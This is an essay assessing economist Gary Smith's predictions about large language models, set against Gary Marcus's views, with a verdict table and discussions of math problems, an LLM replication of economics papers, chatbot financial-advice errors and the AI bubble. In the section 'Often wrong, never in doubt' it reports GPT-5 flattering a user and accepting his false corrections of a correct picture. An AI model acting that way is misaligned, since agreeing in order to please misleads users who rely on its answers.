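Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. He added that he could retire if LLMs alone ever became good at understanding the physical and psychological world. This commits him to more than Smith's claim that right answers aren't evidence of understanding. But the bet didn't specify a failure rate, so Marcus could have won it even if the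 model was right nearly all the time.

A comparison with people would have helped. The *Gary Marcus* page on an unofficial wiki about Alexander's blog quotes Alexander as saying that he later put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. Alexander asked whether she, too, lacked the ability to model the world.

### Where Smith and Marcus differ

Marcus's agreement gives Smith only limited support because the two are not fully independent. Smith has reused Marcus and Davis's prompts, and in 2022 he quoted their description of GPT-3 as "a fluent spouter of bullshit." Some of Smith's and Marcus's recent warnings are also similar. Both say AI stocks are in a bubble, which Marcus has warned about since 2023, according to Fortune (2025). In Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Marcus said LLMs had reached "a point of diminishing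 returns." Smith made the same point in the 2025 podcast by comparing an LLM to a student who reads a tenth physics textbook and finds the same formulas again.

Critics have made the same complaint about Marcus as about Smith. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, agreed with Marcus that the gains from making models bigger would eventually run out, but said that this clearly hadn't happened yet.

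Smith has a doctorate in economics from Yale, whereas Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* Marcus's explanation of LLMs' failures is also easier to test than Smith's. Smith says that LLMs don't know how words relate to the world, whereas Marcus's theory predicts particular weaknesses, such as losing track of where an object is or which event came first.

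Marcus also proposes a remedy, which is to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he discussed what it would take to build a machine that really reasons like a person. This puts him at odds with the Walter Bradley Center, which holds that no computer ever will. Smith offers no such design. When Marks asked him in 2025 what he would tell students seeking a career in AI, he said that unless they had an idea for getting to human-level AI, they would probably make a lot of money without doing the world much good.

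Marcus and Smith differ on policy. Marcus wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that AI "needs substantive regulation," while Smith mainly urges people not to leave important decisions to software.

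## Which of his claims about capability and reliability held up?

Two of Smith's predictions about what LLMs couldn't do have failed, and several others remain undecided. His warnings about relying on LLMs' advice have held up better, mainly as they apply to people who can't check it.

| Claim | Date | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers won't soon match people on the "Smith Test" | May 2022 | Smith published a few trial questions but no full test | Undecided |
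| Chatbots flunk ninth-grade math because they don't know what words mean | February 2024 | The chatbots did fail, but AI tools later solved famous open problems | Mixed |
| More text and more human trainers won't give LLMs critical thinking | April 2024 | An LLM checked thousands of economics papers and extended hundreds | Failed |
| It is "doubtful" that LLMs can find novel ways to boost productivity | April 2024 | The same LLM project made calculations from 496 papers over ten times faster | Failed |
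| Smith is not worried about LLMs replacing him | April 2024 | AI can do much of a junior economist's work, but less of a senior one's | Mixed |
| Musk is wrong that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Some leading chatbots still failed an easy puzzle in January 2026 | Held |
| LLMs are "often wrong, never in doubt" | April 2024 | GPT-5 made confident mistakes but also gave in too easily | Mixed |
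| LLMs can't be trusted for financial advice | 2024 and 2025 | GPT-5 recommended the worse of two loans | Held for novices |
| LLMs flunk the word game Connections | January 2025 | This was a report on the models of the time | Held |
| Large reasoning models do not reason | About 2025 | They solve new problems, but people disagree about what reasoning is | Undecided |
| LLMs will "never be reliable enough" for complex, costly decisions | 2025 | Some experts now trust them with complex work | Undecided |
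| The AI bubble will end in a crash | 2024 to 2026 | No crash yet | Undecided |

### Math, critical thinking and new ideas

The ninth-grade problem came from a University of Waterloo exam. Of 100 students, 68 like lentils, 53 like chickpeas and 6 like neither, so how many like both? Since 94 students like at least one, the answer is 68 + 53 − 94 = 27. In Mind Matters' *Why Chatbots (LLMs) Flunk Routine Grade 9 Math Tests* (2024), Smith wrote that Gemini had given a reader three different wrong answers in four tries and then gave him a fourth, 10.5. ChatGPT 3.5 answered −46. Copilot answered 21 because it did not account for the six students who liked neither.

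Smith concluded that the chatbots tried to use procedures they had seen but couldn't carry them out because they didn't know what the words meant. He added that bigger models would not solve this. He was partly right about size, since developers also changed how they trained the models. But he thought the models would first have to understand their data, which is hard to reconcile with what they have done since. In the November lecture *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) told economists about the "fear and dread (and excitement too)" among mathematicians after AI tools solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with many others.

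In June 2026, Smith cited Goodhart's law in Mind Matters' *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?*. The law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is a fair objection to many test scores, because developers can train a model on questions like those in a well-known test. It is a much weaker objection when a model solves an open problem, because nobody has the answer to train on.

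Whether these proofs show that "large reasoning models" reason depends on what reasoning means. If it means working step by step to the answer to a new problem, Smith is wrong. If it also requires knowing what the symbols refer to, no proof could refute him, and he is just repeating his claim about understanding.

One of Smith's own comparisons shows why the distinction may matter less than he thinks. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he likened LLMs to Nigel Richards, who has won French-language Scrabble championships without understanding the words he spells. Since Richards won without that understanding, Smith has to explain why a task needs more understanding than Scrabble does to show that LLMs will do it badly.

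His article on Connections also claims more than its evidence supports. In the game, players sort sixteen words into four groups of four that have something in common. According to the summary in Mind Matters, Smith concluded that finding statistical patterns in text "is not going to give us AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any intellectual task a person can do), but a poor score in a single word game is weak evidence for that.

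The prediction about critical thinking is easier to judge. Smith and Funk made it after three chatbots failed to question a study of library books and test scores. Cowen (2026), in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, quotes the abstract of a paper by Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro, who gave an LLM a task close to the one those chatbots had failed. They gave it the replication packages (data and code) of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It tried to reproduce each article's calculations, compared the results with the published ones and tested how sensitive the results were. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). It then looked for better ways to do the calculations, and in 496 articles it sped up a calculation more than tenfold with no loss of accuracy. It also developed a new analysis for 923 articles that fitted the original's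 goals and assumptions.

Some of the flagged discrepancies may be minor, such as typing errors in an appendix. But the LLM had to work out what an article claimed, test it against the data and think of something the authors hadn't tried, which involves critical thinking by any ordinary standard. This ability also helps with a cause of Smith's own. He recommended in *Distrust* that journals refuse data-driven research unless the data and methods are public, and an LLM can now check thousands of papers that meet this condition.

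The faster calculations also count against his doubt that LLMs could find novel ways to boost productivity, though they are a modest example. They don't refute his separate 2025 claim that LLMs were not yet boosting productivity in the economy as a whole. Smith wrote that if LLMs were as useful as Cowen alleged, businesses would already be making large profits from them. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites a survey in which about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI for work, but for only about 5% of working hours on average. A tool used so little could be very good and still have a small effect on national output.

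LLMs still have odd gaps in their abilities. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (July 2026) wrote that they were "barely at the novice level" in chess. His post includes a summary by the chatbot Claude that attributes their illegal moves to losing track of the board. Marcus's theory predicts this kind of weakness. Smith can fairly say that success at hard mathematics doesn't guarantee success at something easier.

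### Economists' jobs and Musk's forecast

In April 2024 Smith wrote in Mind Matters that, as an economist, professor and writer, he was "reportedly in imminent danger" of being replaced by LLMs, and added, "I'm not worried." He was speaking only for himself, and he was probably right not to worry, since he is now an emeritus professor.

Younger economists have more reason to worry. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work that staff did. He had been a junior staffer there under President Clinton, and he thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. The other 5% was errands such as getting his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, a new tie. The chair's job is safer because it consists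 mostly of meetings, briefings, speeches and testimony.

Furman is giving an opinion, not reporting an experiment, and he says many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it. But he knows the work well and has built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. He thinks AI can do the kind of analysis and writing that Smith does.

Smith was right to doubt Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that there would be "AI smarter than any one human around the end of next year." He replied in Mind Matters' *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* that Musk's evidence was a graph of computing capacity, which has little to do with intelligence. In January 2026, DeepSeek and the fast version of Gemini 3 still failed the relabeled chess puzzle. That same month, a reader of *Retroactively Validated Hype* pointed out that LLMs were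 making progress on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI was thus ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others, so "smarter than any one human" has no clear meaning. Smith had expected this difficulty when he predicted that only the lawyers would profit from a $10 million bet that a chief executive had offered Musk.

### The Smith Test

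Smith has his own test of the skill he thinks computers lack. In one version, a computer searches data for potentially useful patterns, and a panel of people judges whether its selections make sense. In the version he published in *Turing Tests Are Terribly Misleading* (Mind Matters, 2022), the computer gets a list of correlations, some clearly meaningful and others obviously coincidental, and labels each one. Smith wrote that computers that did as well as humans "might be considered sufficiently competent to make reliable recommendations," but he suspected that this would "not happen soon."

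This is a clearer commitment than Smith usually makes, because here right answers would count in a computer's favor. But he gave only two examples. In one, GPT-3's answer was that a correlation between interest rates and the length of Nobel Prize winners' names was more likely to be meaningful than meaningless. In the other, which he credits only to "AI," the answer was that Trump's tweeting of the word "government" had a meaningful correlation with the price of orange juice.

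The article gives no full list of correlations and no human score to beat, so a model's success on a handful of correlations would not show that it had passed. The labeling version would be easy to run properly. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more of 20 labels right only about 2% of the time, so even a short list could tell judgment from luck. The list would have to be new, because people have discussed Smith's own examples online.

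The replication project by Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro is the closest evidence, and it is encouraging for LLMs. To extend 923 articles in line with their goals, the LLM had to choose analyses that made sense, which is close to the version with a panel. But it started from questions that economists had already chosen, whereas Smith had in mind the harder task of finding a real pattern in a large set of unexplained data.

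### Often wrong, never in doubt

Smith's phrase comes from the April 2024 article. He put several financial questions to ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot, once each. One was about the effective monthly rent in a retirement community that charges $3,500 a month plus a nonrefundable $316,000 upfront. The answer depends on how long the resident lives there. Before interest, the fee adds about $2,633 a month over ten years and about $5,267 over five. None of the chatbots' answers accounted for the length of stay, and in Gemini's answer the fee lowered the rent to $2,422. ChatGPT also calculated that a life insurance policy would return 11,878%.

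Smith tested GPT-5 in August 2025 for a Mind Matters article, *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?*. The model misjudged rotated tic-tac-toe, gave bad advice on a car loan and mislabeled four of five body parts on a possum. By his account, these were the only three prompts he tried, so he didn't leave out any good answers. But he chose the questions after years of looking for LLMs' weaknesses, so three failures out of three don't show how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

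In 2026 Smith reported in Mind Matters that in his recent tests "things have not improved much" and that one apparent improvement did not last. Furman, whose experience was very different, wrote in November that complaints about hallucinations, or invented facts, may once have been fair when people used weaker models badly, but were "barely relevant" to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Neither gives an error rate.

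They may both be right about the AI they used. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, warned that people who didn't pay for GPT-5 and pick the right version sometimes got one of the worst AIs available (quoted in Willison, 2025). Goldsmith-Pinkham cites credit card data showing that only 3% of individuals pay $20 or more a month for AI. So an expert with a paid agent can be right about what AI can do, while Smith's warnings still apply to what most people see.

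"Never in doubt" also has some support. Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four LLMs predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and forecasting football games. The LLMs tended to be overconfident, but so did the people.

In Smith's next test, GPT-5 was still unreliable, but because it gave up correct answers too readily rather than because it was overconfident. In *GPT 5.0 Doesn’t Understand But Is Eager to Please* (Mind Matters, 2025), he described asking for a labeled picture of a possum, but autocorrect changed "possum" to "posse." He then complained about mistakes that weren't there. When he asked why the "foot" label pointed at a shoulder, which it didn't, GPT-5 praised his "good eye" and offered to fix it. It also offered to adjust a "hand" label that was no longer in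 the picture.

### Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Smith ended an August 2025 article on GPT-5 by repeating his argument that people either already know the answer or can't trust the reply. A reader of Gelman's blog objected that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand may mean trying many numbers, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

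The reader used LLMs to write code for charts. He could never remember the exact commands for tasks such as putting one axis on a logarithmic scale, but when he ran the code he could see whether the chart was right. Checking the chart this way works less well when a mistake isn't visible, such as when a program drops some of the data without warning before drawing the chart.

The reply is strongest in mathematics, where people or AI can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One reader of *Retroactively Validated Hype* noted that with such proofs "you don't need to trust it at all," though he thought most everyday problems were more like Smith's puzzles. Even with Lean, somebody has to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove.

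Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work into production, verification (checking whether the output is correct) and judgment (deciding whether it is what we wanted), and says that AI has made production much cheaper. In his dilemma, Smith treats all three as one skill.

The reply is much weaker for a novice who wants advice, as Smith's car loan example shows. He asked GPT-5 whether to borrow $24,000 for one year at 10% or for twenty years at 1%. The interest is about $1,320 on the short loan and $2,490 on the long one, and GPT-5 called the short loan "much better financially" for anyone who could afford the payments. But a borrower who takes the long loan and invests the difference in payments comes out ahead if the investment returns more than 0.48% a year. Discounted at 5% a year, the payments on the long loan are worth about $16,700 today, compared with about $24,600 for the short loan.

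A few of Smith's readers assumed that any mistake must be in the arithmetic. They checked it and found it nearly right, but didn't realize that it was the wrong calculation, so they would probably have chosen the wrong loan. Asking GPT-5 whether it was sure might not have helped either, since it agreed with Smith's false corrections as readily as with his true one.

Still, the dilemma overstates the problem even for novices. Smith himself wrote that readers would know at once that an insurance policy doesn't return 11,878%. They could reject that answer without knowing the right one. Plausible mistakes, like the advice on the car loan, are more dangerous.

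Smith's alternative to using an LLM, in a summary on Mind Matters, is to go to a knowledgeable financial planner. This is sensible for people who can afford one, but he doesn't compare the planners' error rate with the chatbots'. Another reader of *Retroactively Validated Hype* worried that Smith's warnings might deter the people most likely to catch an LLM's mistakes, while the most trusting users carry on.

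### The bubble and his views in 2026

Smith warned in April 2024 that the boom in AI startups might end as badly as the dot-com bubble. In June 2026, he predicted a "frightful crash" in Mind Matters' *Speculation in Large Language Models*. He noted that investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, although the company expected to lose $115 billion in total before turning a profit in 2029. Storm (2026) also argued, in *Russell's Teapot*, that the bubble had peaked. The crash has not come, but Smith gave no date for it, so his forecast can't yet be proved wrong.

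Smith has softened his view of the technology more than his view of the stocks. In 2025 he wrote that LLMs, unlike the internet, were not useful enough for customers to pay what they cost to develop. In the June 2026 article he listed generative AI with railroads and the internet as technologies that were "wonderful and enduring" even though investors lost money on them. He wrote that LLMs "are here to stay and will surely change our lives." He did not say they had become more reliable, and he still listed "unreliable medical and psychological advice" among their harms.
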